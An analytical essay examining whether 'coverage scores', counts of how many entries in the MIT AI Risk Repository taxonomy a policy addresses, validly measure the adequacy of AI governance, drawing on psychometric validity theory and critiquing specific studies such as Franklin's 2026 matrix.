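# Taxonomy coverage as a measure of whether AI risk policy is adequate

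## What a coverage score is and how it is computed

Governments, standards bodies and AI companies have written many documents that set AI policy, including technical standards, official guidance, companies' own safety policies, and statutes such as the European Union's AI Act. Each of these documents is an *instrument*. Whether these instruments are enough is hard to judge. Researchers and advocates often try to do so by checking an instrument against a list of AI risks and calculating the share of the list it addresses. That share is the *coverage score*. When it is low, they tend to report a gap in governance.

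The list is a *risk taxonomy*, which sorts the risks of AI into named categories. Many such taxonomies exist, but much of the recent counting uses the Domain Taxonomy of the AI Risk Repository, a database based at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) built the database from dozens of earlier lists. The taxonomy currently has seven domains, divided into 24 subdomains. An *entry* is a single category at the level being counted. Counts usually use the subdomains, which gives 24 entries.

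| Domain | Entries | What the entries name |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Discrimination and toxicity | 3 | Unfair discrimination; toxic content; unequal performance across groups |
| 2. Privacy and security | 2 | Loss of privacy; attacks on AI systems |
| 3. Misinformation | 2 | False or misleading information; loss of a shared reality |
| 4. Malicious actors and misuse | 3 | Disinformation and surveillance at scale; cyberattacks and weapons; fraud and targeted manipulation |
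| 5. Human-computer interaction | 2 | Overreliance; loss of human agency |
| 6. Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 6 | Concentration of power; inequality and worse jobs; devaluation of human effort; competitive dynamics; governance failure; environmental harm |
| 7. AI system safety, failures and limitations | 6 | AI pursuing its own goals; dangerous capabilities; lack of robustness; lack of transparency; AI welfare and rights; multi-agent risks |

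The entries cover very different kinds of risk. The privacy entry includes a chatbot repeating someone's home address from its training data. Overreliance includes a person in a mental health crisis turning for therapy to a system that is only superficially equipped to provide it. "Competitive dynamics" refers to companies or states racing one another and releasing unsafe systems as a result. "Multi-agent risks" arise when AI systems interact, for instance when several learn to collude in a market. "AI welfare and rights" concerns harm to AI systems themselves, if they turn out to be capable of pleasure and pain.

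### The arithmetic

The basic formula is a fraction:

**coverage score = entries the instrument addresses ÷ entries in the taxonomy**

An instrument that addresses 8 of the 24 entries scores 8 ÷ 24, or 33%. This basic score weights every entry equally, so an entry on leaked addresses counts as much as one on weapons of mass destruction.

Slattery and colleagues ran the count on the documents that supplied their taxonomy. A 2023 publication by the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology scored 8 of 24 (33%). The Generative AI Profile, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued in 2024 as a companion to its risk management framework, scored 10 (42%). The AI Safety Governance Framework, issued by a Chinese standards committee the same year, scored 15 (63%).

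The ranking of the three documents depends on whether subdomains or domains are counted, so a coverage score needs to be reported with its level. If a document gets credit for a domain when it covers at least one of its subdomains, the British document scores six out of seven, or 86%, missing only privacy and security. The American and Chinese documents both score 100%, which removes the 21-point gap between them at the subdomain level. Across the whole collection, the average document covers 67% of the domains and about a third of the subdomains.

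Scorers must also choose what counts as "addressing" an entry. In the count just described, a document addresses an entry if it presents a risk that belongs under it, even if it proposes no response to that risk. Other scorers require more. Some grade each entry on a scale, from low for a bare mention to high for specific measures, and then decide which grade is enough to count.

### Two ways to read the same grid

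Most studies score many documents at once. The results can be shown as a grid with a row for each document, a column for each taxonomy entry, and a tick wherever a document addresses an entry.

Counting the ticks along a row gives the number of entries one document addresses. This is the document's coverage score, and it is meant to measure how complete the policy is. Counting the ticks down a column gives the number of documents that address one entry. This is the entry's *breadth*, which is meant to measure how much attention the risk gets. The two are easy to confuse because both are reported as percentages and people call both "coverage".

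They can differ widely, as an invented country with ten instruments shows. One is a broad AI act that addresses all 24 entries, and the other nine are privacy rules that address only the privacy entry. Environmental harm appears in one instrument out of ten, a breadth of 10%, which would look like neglect on a bar chart beside privacy's 100%. The average instrument addresses 3.3 entries and scores 14%. The instruments that together govern AI in one place at a stated date are its *portfolio*, and a portfolio gets credit for an entry if any instrument in it addresses that entry. This country's portfolio scores 100% because the AI act addresses every risk on the list.

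Real figures can look much the same. In *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) scored 684 US federal documents on the 24 entries. The column totals are very uneven: 332 documents (49%) mention attacks on AI systems and other security weaknesses, 38 mention environmental harm, nine mention multi-agent risks, and none mentions AI welfare. The row totals add up to 2,628 mentions, or 3.8 entries per document, which gives an average score of 16%. Together, however, the 684 documents mention every entry except AI welfare, so their combined score is 23 out of 24, or 96%.

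A critic could therefore report that US federal AI policy covers 16% of the risks, and a defender that it covers 96%, and both would have calculated correctly. The 16% is the average for a single document, which may have no reason to deal with more than a few risks. One of the federal documents in the set, for example, concerns AI training for government purchasing staff. The 96% is the figure for the whole set, but it counts an entry as fully covered even if only one document mentions it in passing. It also counts bills that never became law, since the 684 documents include proposals. When Hung and colleagues count only documents that describe specific measures against a risk, the average drops from 3.8 entries per document to 1.2.

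Averaging the whole grid doesn't resolve this either. The average row score always equals the average column score because both count the same ticks, and a set of documents that each cover a little can have the same average as one thorough law alongside several narrow ones.

### Where the practice came from

Checklists are old, and nobody invented the idea of holding a policy up against one. But the numbers that made coverage counts of AI risk familiar came from the first release of the AI Risk Repository in August 2024. At that point the taxonomy had 23 subdomains, because multi-agent risks were not yet on it. Slattery and colleagues had gathered 43 documents and checked which subdomains each one mentioned. The average document mentioned 34% of them. The range ran from 2 subdomains to 16, and the top score, 70%, belonged to a long report on the ethics of AI assistants by Gabriel and colleagues.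 (The release gives the average as "7 out of 23", which would be 30%. The exact figure is nearer 7.7, and somebody seems to have rounded it down.)

These scores were for lists of risks. To be included in the collection, a document had to propose a taxonomy or another structured classification of AI risks, and most of the documents were academic papers and reports. The 34% therefore measured how much of the merged list the average contributor had thought of or chosen to write about. It did not show what any government had failed to regulate. A paper on the harm that AI may do to animals addresses one of the present 24 entries, and a survey of research on AI alignment addresses three, because each keeps to its chosen subject.

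Press coverage went beyond what the figures measured. FM magazine's *Research uncovers ‘critical’ knowledge gaps in AI governance* put the 34% and the 70% under a headline about governance. ITPro's *MIT just launched a new database tracking the biggest AI risks* added that a quarter of the frameworks covered only about a fifth of the subdomains, and concluded that assessments and studies of AI's dangers were failing to consider every aspect of risk. That conclusion is closer to what the team measured, but it still treats a narrow paper as a failed attempt at a broad one. A few official documents in the present collection, including the NIST profile and the Chinese framework, are part list and part policy, but the count covers only the risks they name, not the actions they call for.

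The March 2026 version covers 74 documents and 24 subdomains. The average document now addresses 8 of the 24, or 33%, with a range of 1 to 20. The average has hardly changed. The top score rose from 70% to 83%, but only because a longer list, by Gipiškis and colleagues, was added to the collection. The previous top scorer, the report by Gabriel and colleagues, still covers 16 subdomains, but its score fell from 70% to 67% because the taxonomy grew from 23 subdomains to 24. A difference between coverage scores from different years may therefore reflect a change in the taxonomy rather than in the documents.

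### Who counts coverage now

Since 2024 the counting has moved from lists of risks to policies, and people put the results to several uses.

Coverage scores are most often used to look for gaps. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, which maintains the Repository, has used language models to classify more than 1,000 governance documents by the risks they cover. The documents come from CSET, a Georgetown University research center, whose *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* states that the aim is to help users see which risks and mitigations governance strategies address and which they neglect. Hung and colleagues compare their federal counts with expert ratings of how vulnerable each sector of the economy is, to find places that deserve a closer look, but they warn that a low count does not show that a risk is inadequately governed. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026) counts how many governance frameworks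 match each of eight risk categories, and infers an "agentic governance gap" from the finding that only purpose-built frameworks cover AI systems that act on their own.

Others compare countries. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) fills in a grid of jurisdictions against four areas of governance, such as the reporting of serious incidents, and finds that only the European Union has binding general AI law in all four. The grid's columns are possible government actions rather than the risks in the MIT taxonomy, but the tallying works the same way.

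People also use coverage counts to set agendas. Franklin (2026), in *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern*, scored 21 instruments against 29 risks and presented the emptiest parts of the matrix as the best places for policymakers to direct new effort and as a source of research questions. Slattery and colleagues themselves suggest a more modest use, in which a company reviewing a design uses the 24 subdomains as a checklist so that nobody forgets a risk before the product ships.

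The checklist is useful if it reminds someone of a risk they had missed, even if 15 ticks are no better than 10. Ranking countries or steering new legislation requires more of the score, because it then has to stand in for how good the policy is. If the score counts mentions, a government could raise it to 100% by adding one paragraph that names every risk it had left out. What would have to be true for a higher score to mean a better policy?

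## State what the score is meant to show

Whether a coverage score is good evidence depends on what it is cited to show. The British publication from 2023 scores 8 out of 24, or 33%. This supports the claim that the document presents risks under eight of the MIT taxonomy's entries, which anyone with a copy can check in an afternoon. Someone who cites the same score to show that British policy neglects two thirds of the risks of AI is making a claim about the country's laws and regulators with no other evidence.

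Psychometricians, who study how to measure things like ability and personality, regularly face this problem when they use exam marks to support claims about a person. They call the issue *validity*. The professional standards for American testing, which Shepard (2016) quotes in *Evaluating test validity*, define it as "the degree to which evidence and theory support the interpretations of test scores" for a proposed use. A score's validity therefore depends on how the score is interpreted and used. A driving theory test may give good evidence that someone knows the road signs but poor evidence that they can park.

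*Validity of Psychological Assessment* (Messick, 1995) extends all of this beyond exams to any coding or summary of what someone has observed, including measures of institutions, such as school dropout rates. A coverage score fits that description because someone codes a document and turns the codes into a number.

### Define adequacy first

People usually interpret a higher coverage score as a sign of a more adequate policy. *Adequacy* here means that the policy reduces the risks it is responsible for to a level that people judge acceptable. People can disagree about each part of that definition. They may disagree about whether a privacy regulator is responsible for AI systems that collude on prices. It may be hard to tell whether a rule reduced fraud, because fraud might have fallen anyway. And a start-up may accept a level of risk that a patients' group finds unacceptable.

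Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, recommend debating the definition of a concept before building a measure of it. Their method for evaluating generative AI systems is borrowed from the social sciences. The researcher starts with a loose idea, such as "text that demeans social groups", narrows it to an explicit definition, and only then writes coding rules and collects data. Keeping these steps separate lets people who would never read a codebook debate the definition. That matters for adequacy because a coder can decide whether a passage mentions fraud but has no special standing to decide how much fraud a country should tolerate.

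Coders can easily skip this step in a coverage study, because the taxonomy supplies the columns and they can start ticking without having described an adequate policy. Developers of AI benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, have often done the equivalent. In *The Benchmark Trap*, Branford and Kraft (2026) cite a review by Bean and colleagues of 445 benchmarks for language models. More than half had a contested definition of what they measured or no definition, and slightly fewer than half had no reported attempt at validation. Branford and Kraft complain that such scores are still presented to the public as evidence of "reasoning" or "safety", much as the MIT team's count of risk lists became a headline about governance.

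### From a text to a call for new law

The psychometrician Michael Kane proposed treating validation as an argument with several steps, each needing its own evidence. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) summarises the steps as scoring, generalisation, extrapolation and decision. In an exam, a marker turns an answer into marks (scoring). The board then assumes that the student would have done about as well on other questions from the same syllabus (generalisation) and that the marks reflect what the student can do outside the exam hall (extrapolation). Finally, someone uses the result to admit or reject the student (decision).

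For coverage, the chain runs from a text to a demand for legislation.

| Kane's step | The step for coverage | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring | Text to code | The coder understood the passage and applied the rule for "addresses" consistently |
| Generalisation | Codes to coverage score | Another reasonable taxonomy, coder or set of documents would give a similar result |
| Extrapolation | Coverage score to adequacy | Policies that address more entries do more to reduce risk |
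| Decision | Adequacy to a call for new law | A new law would fix the shortfall better than the alternatives would |

Suppose a researcher reports that a country's AI act leaves out environmental harm and asks parliament to amend it. A coder looked in the act for passages about energy, water and emissions, found none, and entered a zero. This scoring step is the easiest to check, since a second coder reading the same act would catch most mistakes. *Validation of educational assessments*, a primer, lists the selection and training of raters among the evidence for scoring.

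The researcher then adds up the codes and reports, say, 15 out of 24. Treating that score as a general description of the act assumes that a different list or coder would give a similar result. The score could change, however. Counting by domain raised the British publication's score to 86%. For exams, the primer recommends checking how the examiners sampled the questions and whether different markers agree. A coverage study needs the same checks on its taxonomy, documents and coders.

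Inferring adequacy from the score is much harder. Planning authorities and water agencies may already limit what a data center can use, under laws that predate the AI act and don't mention AI. If they do, we can't tell from the act's silence whether the risk is under control. To find out, the researcher would have to look at the other laws, what the inspectors do, and how much water and electricity the data centers consume.

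A researcher can show that data centers take too much water without showing that parliament should amend the AI act. The water agency might need more inspectors, or a higher price for water might work faster. *A contemporary approach to validity arguments*, a practical guide to Kane's method, treats a defensible decision as the purpose of every assessment, so it makes sense to start from the decision and work backwards. A company that wants a checklist for a design review can stop after the first step, while an advocate who wants a statute needs all four. Messick saw a risk that an argument built this way may be incomplete. Its writer can leave out the weakest assumption, which in coverage studies will often be the one about adequacy.

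The weaknesses also compound. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) proposes, as a heuristic and not a theorem, that the validity of a whole process for testing AI agents is at most the product of the validities of its stages. If three stages lose 30%, 20% and 25%, at most 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75, or 42%, remains. Any percentages for a coverage score would be guesses, but the multiplication shows why better coding can only help so much. Even perfect agreement between two coders that a preamble mentions fraud is no evidence that the policy reduces fraud.

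### What the score leaves out, and what inflates it

Messick named two main threats to the interpretation of a score. *Construct underrepresentation* means that the measure leaves out part of the construct, the property it should capture (here, adequacy). *Construct-irrelevant variance* means that scores differ for reasons unrelated to the construct. Messick thought that every assessment has both problems to some extent.

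Coverage leaves out many differences between policies. For example, both policies in each row below would get the same tick for voice-cloning fraud, in which a criminal phones a woman in her grandson's voice and asks for money.

| What coverage leaves out | One policy | Another policy with the same tick |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | A statute makes it a crime | A ministry publishes advice against it |
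| Enforcement | A regulator opens cases and issues fines | The law gives nobody the job of enforcing it |
| Institutional capacity | The regulator has 60 investigators | The regulator has two, who also handle spam |
| Technical effectiveness | Banks must hold unusual transfers for a day | Voice software must add a watermark, which fraudsters strip out |
| Fit to the instrument's purpose | A telecoms rule that only ever concerned fraud | A general AI act that promised to deal with every major risk |

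The last row is more about the total score than the tick. If each instrument addresses only this entry, both score 1 out of 24, or 4%. That is enough for the telecoms rule, which only needed to address this entry, but it is a very poor result for the general act.

Grading the entries by depth adds some of the missing information. A coder can tell from the text whether a rule is binding and whether it carries a penalty. But the score still can't reflect how many investigators were working this year or how often fraudsters remove the watermark, because those facts aren't in the text.

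Scores can also rise for reasons unrelated to adequacy, the simplest being length. Suppose that any page of policy writing has a 2% chance of mentioning a given risk in passing. A 10-page document then has an 18% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁰) of mentioning it at least once, and a 100-page document has an 87% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). Over 24 entries, the short document would average about 4 ticks and the long one about 21, even though neither government has thought harder about AI than the other. Real drafters don't mention risks at random, but longer documents have more room for passing mentions, and counting those mentions will raise their scores.

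Preambles have a similar effect. EU laws open with numbered recitals, 180 of them in the AI Act, which explain the reasons for the law but impose no duties. American statutes usually have much shorter preambles. If coders count the preamble, part of any gap in score between a European and an American law comes from drafting habits.

A policy's vocabulary can raise or lower its score. Messick distinguished irrelevant *easiness*, as when some pupils in a reading test already know the passage, from irrelevant *difficulty*, as when a test of subject knowledge has such demanding wording that weak readers fail it. Drafters who work from the MIT taxonomy will borrow its headings, which makes ticks easy to earn. An old fraud statute that bans deception "by any means" applies to a cloned voice as much as to a forged letter, but a coder who looks for AI terms will give it a zero.

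Peh and colleagues have a check for easiness that also works well for policy. They design exams in which candidates may use an AI assistant, and they worry that candidates will paste in the question and submit whatever the assistant produces. Before using a question, they estimate how often a low-effort strategy like this would succeed, and they call that rate the floor. For a coverage score, the low-effort strategy is to write a single paragraph that names every risk. If a mention is enough to count as coverage, the floor is 100%.

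Deciding what is irrelevant can be hard, and Messick called the question "tricky and contentious". Some laws are long because specifying real duties takes pages. One way to check is to score each document twice, in full and using only the parts that impose duties. If the ranking changes, the original ranking depended on the preambles.

### Is a good list of risks enough?

A defender of coverage scores might reply that the taxonomy is a careful list, so a policy that covers it must cover the right things. This is an appeal to *content validity*, the degree to which a measure's items are relevant to the construct and representative of it.

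In a coverage study, the taxonomy is like an exam and the policy is like the candidate. Content validity is about whether the exam has the right questions. A policy that covers all 24 entries gets full marks, but that doesn't show that the entries are the right ones for judging adequacy. The MIT taxonomy's entries are all risks, which suits a test of whether drafters know the dangers of AI. A test of adequacy would also have to cover things like whether the regulator has any staff.

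Psychometricians have argued for decades about how much content evidence can show, but they disagree more about what to call "valid" than about what a good set of questions can prove by itself.

Messick (1987), in *Validity*, held that all validity is construct validity and that it needs several kinds of evidence, of which content is one. Even if experts agree that the questions suit the subject, someone still has to show how the scores relate to other measures. On this view, the inference from coverage to adequacy would remain unsupported even if a panel declared the MIT taxonomy complete. Messick also counted the consequences of using a score as evidence, especially harm caused by a flaw in the measure. If a parliament spends a year on an AI law because a coder overlooked an older statute, that wasted year is evidence against interpreting coverage as adequacy.

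In *Validity evidence based on test content*, Sireci and Faulkner-Bond (2014) treat content as a separate form of evidence, one of five in the American testing standards, with its own logic and methods. Researchers can therefore investigate whether a taxonomy represents the risks of AI, for instance with expert panels, before anyone scores a policy. Good evidence of this kind would support the claim that a policy addresses, for example, a third of the recognised risks. It would not show whether the policy works, because that requires a comparison with something outside the taxonomy.

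Robert Lissitz and Karen Samuelsen went further in 2007. They proposed that validity should mainly concern the test itself, starting with its content, and that the test's relation to outside theory and outcomes should be treated separately. Of all the positions in the debate, this one makes coverage scores easiest to defend, because a researcher could build a sound taxonomy, train the coders well, and call the result valid without looking at harm statistics.

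*Terminology, Emphasis, and Utility in Validation* (2008), a reply to Lissitz and Samuelsen, accepts that test developers may read a score narrowly, as describing only how well people perform a certain kind of task. Developers who do so should label the test accordingly, and they give up any richer interpretation. A researcher who read a coverage score this narrowly could not use it to claim that a policy is adequate. "Share of MIT entries mentioned" would be an honest label for the score, but "AI governance index" would imply that it measures adequacy, without any evidence that it does.

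*The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) argues that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the results. A mercury thermometer meets this definition because heat makes the mercury expand. Coverage meets it poorly. If a government hires 50 more inspectors, its policy becomes more adequate, but the text and the score stay the same. Adding a paragraph to the preamble raises the score without changing anything else. It is also doubtful whether adequacy exists as a single attribute of a policy in the way that temperature exists, since it depends partly on what people are willing to accept.

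A defender could reasonably answer that governments that take AI seriously may both write fuller laws and hire more inspectors, in which case scores would rise with adequacy even though adequacy doesn't cause them. Messick would have welcomed this correlation as evidence. It wouldn't satisfy Borsboom and colleagues, and a practical reason to share their doubts is that the correlation might disappear once governments started writing policies to score well. Borsboom and colleagues would have researchers study how an attribute affects the results. For coverage, that would mean following the drafting of a policy to find out why a risk was included and whether anyone planned to address it.

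*Truth and evidence in validity theory* makes a related objection to Kane's approach. Eighteenth-century chemists had strong evidence for their measurements of phlogiston, a substance they believed burning materials gave off, but phlogiston does not exist. If validity depends only on how well the evidence supports a claim, the chemists' interpretations were valid even though they were false. Researchers could repeat this mistake by comparing coverage scores only with other coverage scores. Ten studies that code the same kind of text may well agree, and their agreement could be mistaken for strong evidence about governance even though none of them examined anything but text.

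### The chain applied to Franklin's matrix

Franklin's *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern* (April 2026) is a good case for trying out the chain because Franklin published the scoring rules, the scores and the excerpts behind them. The matrix scores 21 instruments on 29 risks, which Franklin calls subcategories and which fall into eight categories. An instrument gets 0 if it doesn't mention the risk, 1 if it mentions it only in a preamble or a statement of principles, 2 if it has specific requirements or recommended practices, and 3 if audits, penalties, licensing or oversight bodies back them up. The average over all 609 cells is 0.64 out of 3. Franklin reports that 58% of the cells are "not addressed", 30% are "mentioned only", 10% have provisions, and 2% have provisions with enforcement.

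The scale avoids some of the problems with counting mentions, since a preamble can earn only 1 point per risk, however long it is. Even so, a government that published one paragraph naming all 29 risks would average 1.0, well above the 0.64 of the average instrument. On security and conflict, that paragraph would score twice the EU AI Act's average of 0.5.

The scoring is also inconsistent. Franklin states in the summary that no company policy gets a 3 on any subcategory. But Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing the dangers of its most capable models, averages 2.3 in two categories, and an average above 2 requires at least one 3. Perhaps a company's own oversight body counts as enforcement in some of the scores, which the wording of the scale would allow, but not in the summary.

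Franklin concludes that nearly nine in ten "policy-risk intersections" contain either nothing or language with no practical force. That figure is the sum of 58% and 30%, so it describes the 168 category cells (21 × 8), not the 609 subcategory cells. Categories contain between three and four subcategories on average, and combining them hides detail. For example, an instrument with enforced rules on one risk and nothing on three others averages 0.75, which looks like less than a bare mention.

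However, the overall average of 0.64 limits how wrong the claim can be. If more than about 32% of the 609 cells scored 2 or higher, those cells alone would push the average above 0.64. At least two thirds of the cells must therefore record silence or a bare mention, so Franklin's broad point still holds. Franklin's phrase "acknowledgement without action" fits less well, because by far the most common result is no acknowledgement.

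The comparisons between categories are sound as descriptions of these 21 documents. Alignment and control risks average 1.04 and economic and systemic risks average 0.30, a difference that only a lot of miscoding could reverse. Whether it holds for AI governance in general depends on the sample. Franklin chose the documents partly for their relevance to frontier AI, the most capable systems, and such documents tend to discuss dangerous capabilities. A labour ministry's rules on automated dismissal would probably not be included.

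Franklin's finding that enforcement barely exists has the same weakness. The sample includes the Bletchley Declaration, a joint statement that governments signed at a summit in 2023, and several companies' own policies. None of these documents can impose fines. Adding each such document lowers the share of cells with enforcement, even if regulators are enforcing as much as before.

Other conclusions depend on inferring adequacy from coverage. Franklin writes that voluntary company policies outperform the EU AI Act on the risks of frontier systems. The scores support this as a statement about detail in the text, since Anthropic's policy averages 2.3 on alignment and control and the Act averages 1.3. They don't show which of the two makes AI systems safer. Franklin acknowledges that a top score doesn't mean a policy is good or effective, calling it "a reflection of intent as opposed to efficacy".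 Franklin also says that the exercise looks for patterns in coverage and doesn't evaluate the quality of policy. By that account, the title overstates what the method can show.

The matrix doesn't show that the emptiest categories offer the highest marginal return, which is the reason given for starting with them. Estimating a return requires knowing the benefit and the cost, and the matrix contains neither. An empty column could be a neglected danger, a minor one, or one that competition and employment law already handle. (Franklin does mention that society is currently relying on "non-AI policies" to adapt.) Franklin's claim that governance follows what institutions can already do, and not the size of the risk, may well be true, but testing it would require an estimate of how large each of the 29 risks is.

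Franklin also argues that AI companies leave out the risks they contribute to, such as market concentration. The scores on economic and systemic risks, 0.3 for Anthropic's policy and 0.0 for Google DeepMind's, fit this claim. But they fit a difference in scope just as well, because a policy on dangerous capabilities would probably leave out market concentration no matter who wrote it. Reading what the same companies publish about competition and jobs would help tell the two explanations apart.

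### Three claims and the evidence each needs

Most conclusions people draw from coverage scores are versions of three claims. The claims sound alike, but each requires much more evidence than the one before it.

To claim that "this text does not mention X," a researcher needs the complete text with its annexes, a definition of X, and a coder who looked for synonyms. Anyone can refute the claim by pointing to a passage that mentions X. Franklin's finding that eleven subcategories get almost no coverage across the 21 instruments is close to this kind of claim, and readers can check it against the published excerpts.

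**"X gets less attention than Y."** To show this, coders have to apply the same threshold to both risks, and the choice of documents mustn't favour either one. The two taxonomy entries also have to be similarly broad, because a broad entry like "attacks on AI systems" will collect more mentions than a narrow one. Even if a researcher meets these conditions and shows a difference in attention, X may deserve less attention than Y, or need less because older laws deal with it.

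**"X is inadequately governed."** Supporting this claim requires knowing who is responsible for X and which laws apply to it, including laws that never mention AI. It also requires evidence that the measures fail or that nobody enforces them, an estimate of the harm that remains, and a defensible view of how much harm is acceptable. A coverage score provides almost none of this and isn't necessary. Someone with good figures on voice-cloning fraud, prosecutions and losses could show whether governance is working in a country, whether all of its AI policies mention the problem or none do.

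## Check that the taxonomy represents the risks

A policy can score badly because it ignores important risks or because the taxonomy is a poor list of the risks that matter. Policies lose no points for ignoring a risk that the taxonomy omits, but a policy does lose a point for leaving out a listed risk that it has no reason to address.

To judge how likely either problem is, it helps to know where the entries came from.

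### How the MIT team built its list

In April 2024, Slattery and colleagues searched Scopus, a database of academic research, and seven preprint servers for lists to merge. They looked for documents that combined terms for AI, terms for risk, and words like "framework" or "taxonomy". They then added documents found through citations and experts' suggestions, for a total of 17,288 records.

Two screeners marked titles and abstracts as relevant or irrelevant while software learned from their choices and moved the most promising records to the front of the queue. They stopped once 50 records in a row were irrelevant and certain other conditions were met. By then they had screened 7,945 records, and they left the other 9,343 unread. The procedure is designed to find about 95% of the relevant documents. It nearly missed a paper that the team already considered essential, which was several thousand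 places down the queue. A different model brought it up within two records.

The team read 91 documents in full and kept 43. People have since recommended another 122, of which 31 met the criteria, bringing the total to 74. Only 21 of these came from the database search, while 13 came from citations and 40 from recommendations, so the collection depends a good deal on whom the team asked and who answered.

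The team copied out all 1,725 risks in the original authors' words and sorted them using best-fit framework synthesis. In this method, the researcher picks an existing framework that roughly suits the material and codes as many items with it as possible. The researcher then looks for themes among the leftovers, changes the framework to fit them, and starts again. The MIT team began with a six-area taxonomy of language model risks that Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind had published in 2022. The most common leftovers were failures of AI systems, attacks on AI systems, and problems of competition and governance. To make room for them, the team added what is now the seventh domain, among other changes.

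Starting from an existing framework saves time, but Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that it creates a particular "lens". A team that started from a list of military risks might have sorted the same 1,725 items into different entries.

### What the 87% supports

Of the 1,725 risks, 1,506 (87%) fitted an entry in the Domain Taxonomy. This is not much of a test of the taxonomy, because the team had kept revising it until it could code all the relevant risks, which more or less guaranteed a high figure. The other 219 items don't count against the taxonomy, because the team set them aside as too vague or as not describing a risk.

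A real test would measure whether outsiders can place a new set of risks in the taxonomy. Slattery and colleagues report that they haven't run a formal validation study of this kind.

The taxonomy's construction does support the narrower claim that it fairly summarizes what recent, general, English-language frameworks say about the risks of AI. The team excluded documents in other languages and those about a single sector, country or category of risk. All but five of the 74 documents it included appeared after 2020. Where a document specified a type of AI, it was most often language models or generative AI.

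The 74 documents are also not independent of one another. Three of them are successive taxonomies by Weidinger and colleagues, including the one that the MIT team used as its starting framework. The 2021 and 2022 versions share at least 12 of their 13 entries. People who write lists of AI risks read one another's lists, and if they all overlooked a risk in 2023, a merged list would omit it too.

### Two entries that were nearly missing

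The rarest entries show how this can happen. Multi-agent risks appear in five of the 74 documents (7%) and AI welfare in two (3%).

The five documents on multi-agent risks were all added to the collection after its first release. In August 2024, a law that addressed every entry on the list would have scored 23 out of 23 even if it didn't mention AI systems colluding or drawing each other into a conflict, because the list had no entry for those risks.

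The first taxonomy included AI welfare, but only one of the first 43 documents mentioned it, a 2016 paper by Meek and colleagues. If the search had missed that paper, the taxonomy might have had 22 entries instead of 23.

It would be a mistake to read 3% as a measure of how much anyone has written about AI welfare. Slattery and colleagues themselves cite *Taking AI Welfare Seriously*, a 2024 paper by Long and colleagues, but it isn't one of the 74 documents, presumably because it deals with one category of risk. Specialists tend to write about their own subject, so a rule against single-category documents can make a risk with a lively literature look obscure. (The team doesn't apply the rule very strictly. A report by Hammond and colleagues that covers only multi-agent risks did get in.)

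A low percentage can mean that a risk is new, speculative, specialised or out of fashion, so it doesn't show whether the risk belongs in the taxonomy. The two entries suggest that the taxonomy's contents depend partly on accidents of timing and search rules, and that it may have narrowly missed other risks.

### Comparing the list with something else

One way to look beyond the taxonomy is to compare it with material that didn't come from frameworks. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) compared the 967 risks in an earlier version of the Repository with 869 incidents from the AI Incident Database, which collects news reports of harm involving AI. Misinformation made up 6% of the risks but 13% of the incidents, while socioeconomic and environmental harm made up 18% of the risks but 4% of the incidents. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation accounted for 15% of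 the incidents, yet only 37% of the documents in the present collection mention them.

The incidents are not a neutral standard, because a deepfake scam makes the news while a slow decline in the quality of jobs usually doesn't. Rao and colleagues point out that slow harms are also harder to trace. Their data end in January 2025, before AI agents were in wide use. The comparison can test only the balance of the list, because a language model sorted each incident into the most suitable existing category. A harm that needed a new category would have ended up in an old one.

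It's better to look for missing categories by having risks labelled without reference to the existing ones. *The AI Risk Observatory* (2026) did this for a ten-category taxonomy of the AI risks that companies disclose in their annual reports. A language model that hadn't been shown the taxonomy labelled 100 mentions of risk in its own words. It produced 107 different labels for the 96 mentions it processed successfully. The researchers merged near-duplicates by hand into eight themes, such as cybersecurity and fraud, none of which suggested a missing category. However, the result only covers what was in the sample, and four of the ten categories never appeared in it. Annual reports also contain what companies choose to tell investors. The same exercise might well give a different result on complaints to a regulator or interviews with job applicants rejected by an algorithm. It could also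 be tried on the MIT taxonomy.

Researchers who study one setting closely do report omissions. *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (2026) presents 15 categories of risk from AI agents in the workplace and checks them against ten established classifications, including the MIT Repository. It concludes that the existing lists weren't designed for the organisational and operational risks that arise when companies use agents. Anyone who has just built a new taxonomy has a reason to find gaps in the old ones, but the conclusion is plausible because the MIT team excluded documents about a single sector, which is where people would write about such risks.

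*The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* also drew on a different source, experience of auditing AI systems, and arrived at a different list. It has 70 active subcategories in ten categories, one of them devoted entirely to AI that acts on its own. It isn't presented as the only correct way to organise the risks. A policy's coverage scores on the two lists could easily differ without either being wrong.

### Asking a panel

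These comparisons set one text against another, but psychometricians more often ask people who know the subject to judge each item. The psychologist C. H. Lawshe proposed a simple way to do this in 1975, the content validity ratio (CVR). Ayre and Scally (2014) explain and re-examine it in *Critical values for Lawshe's content validity ratio*.

Each expert looks at an item and calls it "essential", "useful, but not essential", or "not necessary". If *n* of the *N* experts call it essential, then

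**CVR = (n − N/2) ÷ (N/2)**

The ratio is −1 if nobody calls the item essential, 0 if half do, and 1 if everyone does. With ten experts, it is (9 − 5) ÷ 5 = 0.80 if nine call the item essential, 0.60 if eight do, and −0.40 if three do.

Lawshe wanted to keep an item only if the panel agreed more than chance would explain. If all ten experts decided by flipping a coin, nine or more would vote "essential" 1.1% of the time (11 ÷ 1,024), and eight or more would do so 5.5% of the time (56 ÷ 1,024). The usual cut-off is 5%, so nine votes pass and eight narrowly fail.

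Ayre and Scally calculate the exact threshold for every panel from five to 40 people. A panel of five, six or seven must be unanimous, while 20 experts need 15 votes and 40 need 26. Adding a person sometimes lowers the share of votes required, since panels of 12 and 13 both need ten. Researchers should check which table they use, because an earlier recalculation by Wilson and colleagues misread the output of a spreadsheet function. Its exact figures are one vote too low for every panel size, so eight votes out of ten would pass when nine are needed.

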